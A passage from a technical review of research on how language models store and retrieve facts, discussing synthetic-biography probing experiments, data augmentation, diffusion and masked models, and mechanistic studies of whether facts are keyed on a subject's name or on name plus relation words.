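1/(6 − *i*) + (1 − 1/(6 − *i*)) × 2.5%

| Attributes already stated | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 18.8% | 22.0% | 26.9% | 35.0% | 51.3% | 100% |
| Measured | 19.2% | 22.9% | 28.5% | 36.8% | 53.3% | 100% |

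The measured accuracies are never more than about two points higher than expected, so adjacency explains almost the whole signal. For the university, the same formula with a base rate of 37.0% gives 52.8%, 58.0% and 68.5% after two, three and four attributes, and the measured values are 53.0%, 57.6% and 69.2%. The formula also fits work city if we also assume that the probe can read it once the entry has stated the employer. It then gives 61.7%, 77.3% and 91.5% at the same three positions, and the measured values are 62.2%, 78.1% and 92.2%. Accuracy for the employer is well above what its formula gives at the later positions, presumably because a work city that has already appeared narrows down the company.

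A single shuffle therefore changes little about where attributes are found. Each person's name still leads to only one attribute, the one that follows it. This might be Anya's major or another person's birthday.

With permute5, the correction has a smaller effect. Excluding the one case in six where the birth city comes next lowers its accuracy at the first position from 58.0% to about 50%. The same correction lowers employer accuracy only from 97.0% to 96.4%. At later positions, birth city accuracy again rises mainly because the birth city is more likely to come next. If the probe could always read it for half the people, and for the others only when it came next, accuracy after four attributes would be about 75%, close to the measured 76.8%. So when the birth city can't be read from the name, processing four other attributes of the same person hardly helps.

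Shuffling probably works because each new order can put a different attribute directly after the name, where the model has no earlier attributes to predict it from. But this can't be the full explanation. With two random orders, the birth date comes first in at least one of them for only 1 − (5/6)² = 31% of people, yet a probe finds the birth month at the first position 87.7% of the time. A model that has had to predict the birth date directly from the name for some people seems to do so for many others too.

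When the biographies are both reworded and shuffled, the probe predicts most attributes accurately before the entry has stated any of them. With multi2 + permute, accuracy is at least 99% for every attribute except employer (93.3%) and work city (90.2%). With multi5 + permute, it is at least 99.8% for all six. The results on bioR, the biographies written by Llama, follow the same trend.

### Where more variety did not help

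Allen-Zhu and Li report a trend that more augmentation makes attributes readable earlier. This holds for the strongest combinations but not in every case. Going from two rewordings to five lowers probe accuracy for the birth city from 70.7% to 44.6% and for the university from 47.8% to 44.0%, while accuracy for the major more than doubles. Adding full names to permute2 raises accuracy for the employer from 61.6% to 91.9% but lowers it for the birth month from 87.7% to 81.5%. With permute5, accuracy is 97.0% for the employer and 58.0% for the birth city, although the program shuffles both the same way.

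The probe's sampling error is only about 0.2 percentage points for accuracies near 50%, far too small to explain the gaps, so these particular models do differ. But the published results give one accuracy per setting and no spread over repeated runs, so they don't show whether two rewordings would again beat five for the birth city if both models were retrained from scratch. Any single result from an intermediate setting is therefore weak support for a theory.

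In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) simplify the problem enough to vary diversity in small steps and repeat each run three times. Each sequence is 50 tokens of random filler with one fact inserted as a source token followed later by its target token. Each of ten templates sets the statistics of the filler and the positions of the two fact tokens. During training, each of the 100 facts appears in between one and nine of the templates, and all facts appear about equally often in total. Behnia et al. then test whether the model can supply the target in a template where it has never seen that fact.

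When each fact appeared in only one or two templates, the models recalled it almost perfectly in those templates but mostly failed in new ones, even with further training. Low diversity only delayed learning in one version, where facts appeared at the same two positions in every template. Each sequence contained just one fact, so the models can't have linked it to another fact. They had linked it to features of the surrounding text, such as the target's position in the sequence. Removing other attributes from a biography therefore wouldn't guarantee that a model stores the remaining one on the name.

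Diversity also slowed learning. After about 3,000 training steps, models trained on moderately diverse data had the best recall in new templates, because those trained on very diverse data had not yet learned the facts even in familiar templates. By 16,000 steps, the high-diversity models had overtaken the rest. Too little training could produce dips like the one between multi2 and multi5, but it probably does not explain that dip, since all the biography models had learned their training text almost perfectly.

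Behnia and colleagues then effectively ran a probing experiment. They froze a model trained at the lowest diversity and retrained only its output layer, a linear map from the last hidden state, on highly diverse data. Recall in new templates barely improved. When they instead froze a high-diversity model and trained a new output layer on low-diversity data, recall was perfect. So diversity had changed the hidden states themselves, and retraining the output layer could not make up for low diversity. The models are tiny, with hidden states of 32 numbers, but the result agrees with the probing results from the biography models.

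There is less agreement on which kind of variety matters most. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a 44-million-parameter model on similar biographies, composing a new one each time a person came up. They held back some sentence templates for each person and tested whether the model could complete those with the right attribute. When they compared training sets, random sentence order was crucial and some variety of wording was also needed. Because all their sentences contain the full name, this seems to conflict with the multi2 + fullname result, where a fixed order did no harm to five of the six attributes. However, Zucchet and colleagues scored the model's own predictions in unfamiliar sentences, whereas the multi2 + fullname result is based on the accuracy of a probe.

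### People with one entry, among people with many

The comparisons so far change the text about every person. Allen-Zhu and Li also tested whether adding people with several entries to the training data affects the results for people with only one. They added 100,000 new people, the "celebrities", each with five reworded and shuffled entries. The original 100,000, the "minority", kept a single entry with its sentences in random order, as in permute1. The two groups share no full names. After pretraining the model on all the biographies, they fine-tuned it on questions about the celebrities and tested it on questions about the minority.

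The model answered 4.4% of the questions about minority people correctly without the celebrities and 86.8% with them. On bioR, where a minority person has one Llama-written biography and a celebrity has five, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. The results were nearly the same when Allen-Zhu and Li instead fine-tuned on questions about half of the minority and tested on the other half.

Adding celebrities to the training data seems to change how the model stores the minority's attributes. Position-based probing finds them at earlier positions, and query-based probing finds more of them from the name alone. The text about the minority is unchanged. Each person still has one entry, in one wording and one order, and the earlier attributes still identify the person just as well. So a model can chain attributes when the text is fixed, but it doesn't have to. How it stores the facts in Anya's entry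 depends on what it has learned from other people's entries.

The benefit is smaller when the two groups' biographies differ in form. Allen-Zhu and Li tested a minority whose sentences always came in the standard order alongside celebrities whose sentences were shuffled. They also tested a minority with the full name in every sentence alongside celebrities with the name only at the start. Accuracy on the minority rose in both cases, but by less than when the formats matched. Minority accuracy reached 82.2% when both groups in bioR had full names throughout. A model can presumably distinguish a fixed-order entry from a shuffled one after a sentence or two, and can then continue to process the two differently.

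To test whether the celebrities help simply by adding more varied English, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on a half-and-half mixture of bioR and WikiBook, 16 gigabytes of text from Wikipedia and books. They report that celebrity data still gave a significant gain in all their comparisons. Since Wikipedia already contains many biographies of real people, this also suggests that the helpful text has to resemble the minority's entries fairly closely.

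Zucchet and colleagues offer a partial explanation of how the benefit could pass from one group to the other. Their models went through a long plateau during training, when their predictions reflected which attributes were common but nothing about any individual. During the plateau, the models came to direct more attention to the name when predicting an attribute. Training corrections travel back along the same connections, so if attention at "worked at" goes mostly to the name, an error about the employer changes how the model processes the name. Otherwise the correction is spread over irrelevant words.

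They tested this by training a new model from scratch using the attention patterns of one that had already passed the plateau, and the plateau disappeared. Attending to the name isn't specific to any one person, so a model could learn to do it from people who appear often in the training data and then apply it to everyone else. Consistent with this, showing some people more often than others shortened the plateau, as long as the imbalance wasn't extreme.

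This is only a partial explanation. The people in these experiments never had a fixed biography, so the models had no memorized text to rely on. The experiments therefore measured how quickly a model learns to use the name. In the original experiment, the model could use either the name or the memorized text to recall a minority person's attributes, and adding celebrities changed which one it used. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that the effect is larger in the original set-up because each minority person has only one biography, which the model sees repeatedly.

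### Does paraphrasing help larger models?

Paraphrasing has had mixed results on ordinary text. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) continued the training of OLMo-2, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters, on 36 recent documents that included scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports. They compared repeating each document with cycling through the original and nine paraphrases. In one comparison with the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about stated facts was 38.0% with repetition, 38.9% with paraphrases, and 39.9% when they replaced the documents with textbook chapters, blog posts and forum answers on the same material.

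These differences are tiny compared with those in the biography experiments. Part of the reason may be batch size, the amount of text a model processes between weight updates. Lee and colleagues found that paraphrasing helped only with smaller batches. They use this to reconcile the large gains in the biography experiments, which used batches of 96 sequences, with a 2024 study by Chang and colleagues that reached a different conclusion about paraphrasing. The material also differs, since an argument in a court opinion has no single name a model could attach it to. And OLMo-2 had already learned from a huge variety of text before it saw the new documents. If the celebrity result carries over, such a model would need fewer paraphrases to store a new fact well.

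*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a production language model, nevertheless says the biography study motivated the model's developers to rewrite factual documents in the training data. At first they rewrote the most useful sources, mainly Russian-language encyclopedias, and the rewritten text made up about 5–10% of the tokens in a continued training run. Longer runs did not bring the expected gains on factual questions and sometimes did worse than shorter ones. The developers then extended the rewriting to a much broader collection of factual web pages. They say the largest contributors to the final model's gains on factual questions were rewriting documents and changing how they collected and filtered them to miss fewer useful ones. Because the final model combined these changes, its gains can't be attributed to rewriting alone.

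## When does an attribute stay attached to another attribute?

Once a person's entries are both reworded and shuffled, a probe can read nearly every attribute from the name. To see what happens when only part of the order varies, Allen-Zhu and Li built another version of the data for *Physics of Language Models*, which they call "couple". It ties the six sentences into three pairs. The birth date always comes just before the birth city, the university just before the major, and the employer just before the work city. The program shuffles the pairs, which gives 3! = 6 possible orders. Each person has one, two or five entries, with the full name only in the first sentence. One of Anya's might run:

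> Anya Briar Forger studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Her subject was Communications. She had a professional role at Meta Platforms. Her desk was in Menlo Park, CA. She has her birthday on October 2, 1996. Her home town was Princeton, NJ.

They used position-based probing again, but sorted the results by which attributes the model had already processed, not just by how many. The model may or may not have processed each of a target's five other attributes, which gives 2⁵ = 32 cases per target and 192 in all. The pairing rules out most of these. For example, the model can't have processed Anya's major but not her university. For the birth city, only 12 of the 32 cases can occur, four with the birth date already in the text and eight without it.

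Accuracy for the birth city is much higher once the birth date has appeared. The same is true for the major once the university has appeared, and for the work city once the employer has. This dependence weakens with more entries per person, but Allen-Zhu and Li still found it with five.

Part of the increase comes from the order of the sentences. The two sentences of a pair are adjacent, so whenever the model has processed Anya's birth date but not her birth city, the birth city comes next. Any model that can recite the entry should predict the city well there, however it stores it. The eight cases without the birth date are more informative, and their accuracy stays lower even with five entries. In the fully shuffled data (multi5 + permute), which also has five reworded entries per person, a probe reads both the birth city and the major with 100% accuracy at the first position. Keeping each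 pair in order is therefore enough to stop the model from storing these attributes fully on the name, even though everything else about the entry varies. This is probably because the birth city never directly follows the name, so the model never has to predict it without first seeing the birth date.

Only the employer fully determines the attribute paired with it. The university doesn't determine the major, because about 333 people share each university and their majors are spread over 100 subjects. When the university and major come first in an entry, the model must therefore also use the name, the exact wording or both to predict the major.

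### A link in the data themselves

In the couple data, the work city depends on the employer both because the text has a fixed order and because each company is tied to one city. Other versions of the data help separate these causes. With one shuffled entry per person, the work city becomes readable once the employer has appeared, even with other sentences in between, which neither adjacency nor a fixed order can explain.

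The rule also shows up in a model that stores almost everything else on the name. With five rewordings and the full name in every sentence (multi5 + fullname), a probe at the first position predicts the other five attributes with at least 98.1% accuracy, but it predicts the work city with only 58.8%. The table gives first-token accuracy for the work city, in percent, by the number of attributes already in the text. The base rate is 14.8%.

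| Training entries | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed entry | 15.4 | 15.4 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 69.1 | 100 |
| multi2 + fullname | 66.2 | 71.4 | 72.7 | 74.5 | 76.5 | 99.9 |
| multi5 + fullname | 58.8 | 65.1 | 67.2 | 68.6 | 72.0 | 99.9 |
| multi5 + permute | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Even the 58.8% doesn't show that the model has stored the work city on the name. The 69.1% in the first row probably comes from the employer, which the model is about to name. The 58.8% could come from the employer too, because with multi5 + fullname the employer is already readable after the name.

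It is a little odd that the score isn't higher, because a linear probe could learn each company's city if the hidden state had clearly separated vectors for the companies. Presumably the hidden state encodes the employer well enough for a probe to predict the company's first token, but not cleanly enough to predict the city. Allen-Zhu and Li relate the link between company and city to the fact that, across the bioS models, fine-tuned models answer questions about work city less accurately than questions about any other attribute.

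Shuffling removes most of the problem. In half of all shuffled entries, the work city comes before the employer, so the model has to predict the city before the company appears in the text. With five independent shuffles, this happens at least once for 1 − (1/2)⁵ ≈ 97% of people. The model may then store Menlo Park directly on Anya's name, or it may recall Meta from her name and look up Meta's city in a later layer. Probing the last layer can't distinguish these two cases, and the difference may not matter for answering a question about her.

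Zucchet and colleagues describe every fact in their version of the biographies as atomic, meaning that none can be derived from another, although the six attributes still include a location. Their results on how quickly models learn to use the name therefore don't show how a model handles a fact that follows from another.

### A model that reads in both directions

The models so far predict each token only from earlier ones, so sentence order determines which clues are available. Allen-Zhu and Li asked whether a model that also reads later text would avoid the problem. They changed the GPT-2 architecture so that each token attends to the whole text, as in BERT.

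A model that can already see the next word can't train by predicting it, so it trains on masked words instead. The training program selects each word in the text with a probability of 15%. It replaces 80% of the selected words with a mask marker and 10% with a random word, and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged. The model has to predict the original word in all three cases. To test extraction, the experimenters put one mask marker after the question for each token in the answer, and count the answer as correct only if the model gets every token right.

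The model did well on birth dates and majors but poorly on the other attributes, even though it trained for nearly twice as many steps as the left-to-right model. Augmentation did not solve the problem. In query-based probing, the attributes that a probe could read from the name were largely those the model could give in answers.

Allen-Zhu and Li explain this by links between the words of a single attribute. If training hides "Bellevue" but leaves "WA" visible, the state is a strong clue to the city, and the model learns to rely on it. A question hides both words, so the clue is missing. The month, day and year of a birth date are independent of each other, and many majors are single words, so these attributes contain no such clues. The explanation also fits the failure of augmentation, because rewording and shuffling leave the string "Bellevue, WA" intact. A left-to-right model also uses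 the link to predict "WA" from "Bellevue", but it has to predict "Bellevue" before it processes the state.

It is less clear why the masked model attached birth dates to the name. Anya's university, major and employer together would usually identify her too, and the masked model reads in both directions, so it can use them even though they come after the date.

Training resembles a question only when it selects every word of an attribute at once, which is rare. It selects each word with probability 0.15, so it selects all *m* words of an attribute together with probability 0.15ᵐ. Over the longer training run, which makes about 1,000 passes over the basic data, it selects a one-word major about 150 times and a two-word city and state together about 23 times. For the four words of "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", the expected number is about 0.5, so for many people the model never has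 to restore the whole name at once.

### Training with more of the text hidden

Masked diffusion models are a newer kind of language model that also reads in both directions. They generate text by starting from mask markers and filling them in over several steps. In training, the share of hidden tokens, *t*, varies from 0 to 1 across examples. If all values of *t* are equally likely, the chance of hiding all *m* tokens of an attribute is the average of *tᵐ*, or 1/(*m* + 1).

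| Length of the attribute | All selected, at a fixed 15% | All hidden, at a random share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 50% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 33% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 20% |

These models should therefore rely less on links within an attribute. They should also rely less on links between attributes, because training often hides the birthday and university as well as the employer. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) makes the general point that random masking trains a model on a vast number of token orders, not only left-to-right.

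Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, tested such a model on biographies like Anya's. They used 100 people from a replication of the 2023 data, with the sentences in a fixed order and the name only in the first one. They fine-tuned LLaDA, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1, a left-to-right model of the same size. They also trained a third version, based on Llama, to write out each biography from a copy with 5–95% of its tokens hidden. Forward questions give the name and ask for an attribute, and backward questions give three attributes and ask for the name. The table shows scores in percent. The paraphrased version of the data has five rewordings per person.

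| Model | Forward, no paraphrases | Forward, paraphrases | Backward, no paraphrases | Backward, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary training | 12.1 | 96.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| LLaDA | 89.2 | 99.1 | 69.6 | 85.7 |
| Llama, masked copies | 97.1 | 96.5 | 59.8 | 81.6 |

A single fixed entry was enough for the diffusion model to answer most questions. It was also enough for a left-to-right model trained to restore hidden text, so reading in both directions isn't essential. As a control, Pan and colleagues kept the same method but replaced the masked copy with random tokens, and accuracy fell to the level of ordinary training. The model evidently needs to restore partly hidden text, since putting varied text in front of the biography didn't help.

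This doesn't contradict the 2023 result, because the experiments differ in too many ways. The BERT-like model started from random weights and learned 100,000 people, while LLaDA had already trained on an enormous body of text and learned only 100. Pan and colleagues also gave partial credit, by measuring how many of the correct answer's words appeared in the model's answer. "Princeton" without "NJ" would earn some credit from them and none from Allen-Zhu and Li. But prior training and lenient scoring can't explain the gap between LLaDA and ordinary Llama, since both had these advantages. (Llama's 12.1% also suggests that broad prior training doesn't by itself remove the need for paraphrases.)

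LLaDA may have done better than the BERT-like model because of the share of text hidden during training. Pan and colleagues varied this share on a different dataset of 60 statements that link invented names to descriptions. Fixed shares of 50% and 75% could work as well as random ones, but results varied considerably with the share. A direct test would be to retrain the BERT-like model on the original 100,000 biographies with a random share of words hidden, then run the name-only probe. Pan and colleagues measured answers but did not probe the hidden states, so their results don't show whether LLaDA stored the attributes on the names.

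### Is it the training task or the architecture?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional LMs are Better Knowledge Memorizers?*, give more credit to the architecture. They further trained several models on 12,290 facts from Wikipedia's "Did you know" column, showing each fact 1,000 times. Their best single model was the 770-million-parameter Flan-T5, in which one part reads the input in both directions and another writes the answer from left to right. It answered 46.1% of the basic questions correctly, against 1.5% for Llama 3.1 with ordinary training. Llama reached 16.1% when they trained it, like Flan-T5, to restore missing stretches of text.

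The training task helped Llama in both studies, but only Pan and colleagues found that it closed the gap. The number of facts may be part of the reason. Zhang and colleagues found that the accuracy of two smaller left-to-right models dropped sharply as the training set grew from 100 facts to 3,500, while Flan-T5 stayed fairly steady. A set of 100 biographies may be too small to reveal the difference. Zhang and colleagues also updated all the weights of Flan-T5 but only a small set of added weights in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

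Their task is also quite different from asking where Anya works. One fact is that Kanye West originally wrote the chorus of "Gold Digger" from a female point of view. The basic question asks for which song he did this, so it repeats nearly the whole sentence without the title. This is close to Flan-T5's training task, whereas a left-to-right model had to predict the title before reaching the words about a female point of view. Flan-T5 still answered 33.3% of reworded questions, so it had learned more than the exact sentences. But each fact is a single sentence, with no series of attributes that could form a chain. Flan-T5 also fills in a hidden stretch word by word and can use the words it has already written, so it avoids the difficulty that the BERT-like model had with "Bellevue, WA".

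Diffusion models still have that difficulty to some extent. *DiffER* (He, Wei et al., 2026) trained LLaDA on 1,513 statements of the form "A's parent is B" and found that some wrong answers were garbled names, such as "Charles Bhermerhorn" for "Charles Schermerhorn". It then changed the masking so that hiding any part of a name hid all of it. Accuracy on a question in the trained wording rose from 92.0% to 96.2%. This supports the idea that links within a name can interfere with recall, though the gain was small, perhaps because LLaDA's training already hides whole names fairly often.

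Wording had a much larger effect. He and colleagues removed all paraphrases from the statements and fine-tuned the model on one form of question. Accuracy dropped from 92.0% on "Who is A's parent?" to 24.5% on "Whose child is A?", which has the same answer. For companies and their chief executives, a similar rewording lowered accuracy only from 83.7% to 77.8%. The fine-tuning questions covered the same facts as the test, so even the 92.0% reflects memorized answers more than an ability to extract facts about held-out people. The results therefore don't conflict with Pan and colleagues' high scores, but they show that a diffusion model can still depend heavily on one wording.

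### What the name means to a model that reads ahead

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses causal tracing to compare where two diffusion models and left-to-right models of similar size retrieve facts. Causal tracing hides the subject's name so that the model can no longer give the answer, then restores individual hidden states from an intact run to see which ones bring the answer back. In both kinds of model, those states are at the last token of the subject's name, in the early and middle layers. So a model that reads in both directions can also retrieve facts at the name.

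Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, found that at the name's position in LLaDA, the first attention layer combines the name with the words that express the relation, and the next few layers use the combination to look up the fact. A left-to-right model can't do this if those words come after the name. When Guo and colleagues hid the subject and left the answer visible, the same process took place at the answer's position, which may help explain why diffusion models can answer backward questions.

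Query-based probing would be a harder test for LLaDA than for the original biography models, because it leaves out words that LLaDA normally combines with the name before looking up a fact. A low score could mean that LLaDA had attached the employer to other attributes, or only that it needed the rest of the question.

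## Is the key the name alone, or the name with the words that state the relation?

A phrase such as "was born on" can make a birth date easier for a probe to read, and Allen-Zhu and Li suggest this may be because the model associates the date with the structure of the sentence. The key to a fact may therefore be the name together with the words that state the relation, such as "had a professional role at" for an employer. If the name alone is the key, a probe should find Anya Briar Forger's employer as soon as the model has processed "Forger".

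A question such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" contains both the person's name and words that state the relation, in this case employment. A model could answer it whether the key is the name alone or the name with those words, so correct answers can't show which key the model uses.

The position-based results on well-augmented data suggest that the key is the name alone. With five reworded and shuffled entries per person, a probe at the first position can identify nearly every employer, even though the words just before that position usually introduce something else, such as the university. The model evidently doesn't need to process "had a professional role at" first.

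However, each attribute has its own trained change to the embeddings. Like the adjustable end token in query-based probing, that change can give the frozen layers a cue about which attribute to retrieve. The two probes therefore show that a well-augmented model needs no biography text besides the name to retrieve an employer, but not that it can do so without any cue.

### From the name to the answer, step by step

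Besides attention, each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward network, which transforms every token's vector separately. In a simple form, it computes

FF(*x*) = Σᵢ *σ*(*k*ᵢ · *x*) *v*ᵢ

where *σ* turns negative numbers into zero. If the token's vector *x* matches the pattern *k*ᵢ, the network adds the vector *v*ᵢ to its output. Researchers therefore often describe these networks as a store of keys and values. If *k*ᵢ matches the full name "Anya Briar Forger", then *v*ᵢ could contain facts about her.

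Zucchet and colleagues describe how a model might use such a store to complete a biography sentence. In the first layer, attention gathers the parts of the name at its last token. "Forger" alone fits about 100 people, but its hidden state now represents the full name. Feed-forward networks in the following layers match that name and add the person's facts to the same hidden state. When the model later reaches "had a professional role at", attention in a late layer uses those words to select the relevant fact from the hidden state at "Forger".

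In this recall circuit, the model retrieves all of a person's attributes at the name and uses the relation words to select among them. It would retrieve Anya's employer at "Forger" even in a sentence about her birthday.

Most of this picture comes from earlier work on models trained on ordinary text. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) intervened on the attention links between tokens to find out when information reaches the point of prediction. Information from the relation words arrived first, followed by information from the subject's name. They also found that early feed-forward networks add many of the subject's attributes to the hidden state at the last token of the name, and late attention then extracts the one needed for the prediction. However, the attention heads (parallel units within an attention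 layer) that do this often encode links between subjects and attributes in their own weights, so this last step may add knowledge as well as select it.

Zucchet and colleagues' own measurements are narrower. Besides the growing attention to the name when the model predicts an attribute, they found that in the first layer, the last token of the name soon attends strongly to the rest of the name. This second pattern may be peculiar to their data, because each person has a particular set of sentence templates, so recognizing the person also helps the model predict the wording that comes next. They describe their whole attention analysis as "purely correlational", and it does not account for what information the attention carries.

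Their other experiment was an intervention in which they trained a new model with attention patterns taken from another model. Patterns from later checkpoints generally helped the new model learn faster, but patterns from very early checkpoints were worse than those of an untrained model. Those early checkpoints attended mostly to the relation words, which indicate that a company comes next but not which one.

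This is good evidence that a model has to attend to the name to learn facts about people efficiently. It doesn't show that the facts appear at the last name token, or that late attention selects among them. The training data also couldn't separate the name's role in the key from that of the relation words, because every sentence gave both before the attribute.

### All the attributes in one vector

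The strongest case that the key is the name alone comes from the small model that Ravfogel and colleagues trained on random facts. They prove that a subject's starting vector can hold all of its attributes, each in its own block of numbers. The feed-forward network then only has to select the block for the requested attribute. For example, the relation token can add a large negative number to every other block, so that the activation function *σ* sets those blocks to zero.

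Such a vector need not be very long. For *N* subjects with *R* attributes each, their construction uses 6*R* log *N* + 1 numbers. For six attributes and 100,000 subjects, that is about 415 with natural logarithms or 600 with logarithms to base 2, and the hidden states in the bioS models have 768. (The construction treats each subject as a single token, so a real model would first have to assemble the name.)

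The researchers then tested whether the trained network stores the facts or only selects among them. They froze the network, drew a new set of random facts, and calculated starting vectors that would encode the new facts in the same way as the old ones. Without further training, the network correctly answered a substantial share of questions about the new facts, which would be very unlikely if it had stored the old facts itself.

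The model's mistakes fit the same account, because in most of them the name had retrieved the right person's facts but the relation had failed to select the right one. With 16 attributes per subject and vectors of only 48 numbers, which is too few, the model answered 59% of questions correctly. In 84% of its errors, it gave a different attribute of the right subject, as if it had answered "Princeton" when asked for Anya's employer. A wrong answer chosen at random would be another of the subject's attributes 0.37% of the time.

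Even so, the hidden state after the name may not be the best place to look for these attributes. Ravfogel and colleagues trained another one-layer model on ordinary sentences about real people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. A linear readout found the right answer 71% of the time from the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, but only 52% of the time after the layer had processed them. For people, the figures were 85% and 57%. They attribute the drop to training, which rewards the model at the name for predicting the next word, usually something like "was", and only requires the attributes to be available to later tokens.

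### Exchanging one half of the key

Activation patching tests the name and the relation words separately by copying a hidden state from one prompt into another and checking how the answer changes. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, used it on four models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters with eight kinds of prompt. One prompt asks for the capital of France, and another asks for the language of Japan. Agarwal copied the hidden state at the last token of the second prompt into the same position in the first.

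Copying the state in the early layers left the answer as "Paris". In the middle layers, the answer changed to "French", so the copied state carried the relation but not the country. In the late layers, it became "Japanese". At the layer where the relation alone transferred best, the model gave answers like "French" 79–86% of the time and copied answers like "Japanese" at most 11% of the time. In the 32-layer Llama 3 model, the relation began to transfer at around layer 10 and the subject at around layer 20.

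Agarwal also copied the hidden state at the subject's token, for example from "Japan" to "France". In the early and middle layers, this changed the answer 90–100% of the time, whereas copying the last token's state did so only about 2.4% of the time. In the late layers, the pattern reversed. Information about the subject evidently stays at the subject's token while the relation reaches the end of the prompt, much as expected from the recall circuit. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) cites similar work in which researchers isolated the relation at the last token and inserted it into other prompts.

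But this doesn't show that "Tokyo" is already present at "Japan". In the earliest layers, copying the token's state is little different from replacing the word, and later layers can still look up the capital. The relation also comes before the subject in the prompt "The capital of France is", so the hidden state at "France" may already combine the two. Five of the six questions about Anya have this order too, as in "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", while the biographies put her name first. A model that retrieves a fact at the relation words in a biography might therefore retrieve it at the name in a question.

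Relation words can also contribute information that doesn't depend on the person. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) identifies attention heads that read from the relation words and hardly at all from the subject. After "had a professional role at", such heads would raise the scores of many companies, whoever the sentence is about. Other parts of the model have to supply the link to Anya, and their contributions are added to those of these heads.

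The relation words may matter more when the name is short. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, used causal tracing on prompts whose subject is a single token. They found that the token just after the subject mattered more for recall than it did with longer names. They suggest that a long name gives the model several positions at which to build up knowledge about the subject, while with a short name some of this happens at the next token. If so, the invented people, who have three-part names, are a favourable case for storage on the name.

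### Four inputs and one classifier

In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025, revised 2026), Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues tested the role of the relation words using invented biographies of 10,000 people. Each person has a first name, a last name and six attributes, with job and blood type replacing major and work city. Each person also has only one entry, which gives the name once, at the start, and the attributes in a fixed order. They fine-tuned pretrained Llama-3.2 3B, Pythia 2.8B and Qwen-3 4B models on these entries.

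They fine-tuned each model in two ways. Two-stage training covered all the biographies first, then questions about half of the people. Mixed training combined the same biographies and questions from the start. They then froze the model and trained a linear classifier on its final hidden layer to predict an attribute from one of four inputs. They trained the classifier on 9,000 people and tested it on the other 1,000.

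The table shows the inputs for the fourth attribute, the job, of an invented person, Meghan Charles. The last three columns show when each possible key would be available.

| Input | What the model processes | Name alone | Name with relation | Earlier attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | "Meghan Charles" | yes | no | no |
| Name and relation | "Meghan Charles was involved in work as" | yes | yes | no |
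| Earlier text without the relation | Birth date, birth city and the opening of the university sentence | yes | no | partly |
| Full text | Everything up to "was involved in work as" | yes | yes | yes |

The classifier did far better on the two inputs that contain the relation words. To see how much the rest of the biography adds, Zhang and colleagues divided the classifier's accuracy on the name and relation by its accuracy on the full text. For the job, this ratio was 81.6% in the Llama model after mixed training and 47.8% after two-stage training. With mixed training, it was at least 56% for every attribute. They conclude that a model given mixed training encodes a fact from the name and the relation, which a question also contains, while a model given two-stage training depends on the full preceding text.

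The relation words must make the person's own job easier to retrieve or to read. They can't have helped merely by revealing that the answer is a job, because the classifier for jobs chooses only among jobs. The heads that promote every answer of the right kind therefore wouldn't help it.

Still, the name alone may retrieve facts that this classifier misses. The classifier reads the final layer, where the hidden state after "Meghan Charles" mainly serves to predict the next words of the biography. The input without the relation ends with words that introduce the university, so the model is about to name a college. The classifier may fail to find the job there only because the final layer is representing something else. Zhang and colleagues also describe no change to the embeddings, so their classifier gets less help than the query-based probe in extracting an attribute from a name.

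The 47.8% figure is a ratio of two accuracies, and it shows that even the two-stage model can often supply the job without the earlier attributes. Some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar wording of the short input. In the biographies, the name always leads into the birth date, and the sentence about the job starts with a pronoun.

These results also come from data with one fixed entry per person, the kind on which storage on the name is weakest. The 2023 probes found almost nothing about the employer after the name on such data either. Zhang and colleagues didn't repeat the test with reworded and shuffled entries. Their models were also fine-tuned on the biographies, not pretrained on them from random weights, so they may have reused ways of recalling facts learned from ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues limit their conclusions to facts learned in fine-tuning.

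### A theory in which the relation is part of the key

Xu and Chen (2025, revised 2026), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, treat the relation as part of storage from the start. They analyse a transformer with one attention layer and one feed-forward network. Each training sentence contains some irrelevant context, a subject *s*, a relation phrase *r* and an answer *a*. For simplicity, they use only one relation, such as birthplace, but many phrases can express it, such as "was born in" or "hails from". These phrases come from a shared set of *M*. A frequent fact appears with *K* of them and a rare fact with one.

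In pretraining, the model learns to predict the phrase from the subject, and the answer from the subject and the phrase. Xu and Chen prove that attention learns to ignore the irrelevant context. When the model predicts the answer, it gives similar weight to the subject and the phrase, with neither weight more than twice the other. The architecture also adds the last token's own vector, so the feed-forward network receives approximately

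*x* = *α*ₛ*s* + (1 + *α*ᵣ)*r*

where *α*ₛ and *α*ᵣ are the attention weights. The key is therefore the sum of a name and a relation phrase. After the name alone, the model has learned to continue with a phrase like "was born in", so it doesn't give the answer.

In this theory, a question consists of the subject and a format token *p*, which stands for everything else in the question, and it contains none of the original phrases. Fine-tuning on some people's questions has to make *p* work in place of those phrases, even for people whose questions were left out of fine-tuning. Xu and Chen describe this as turning the question format into a trigger for the relation features the model learned in pretraining.

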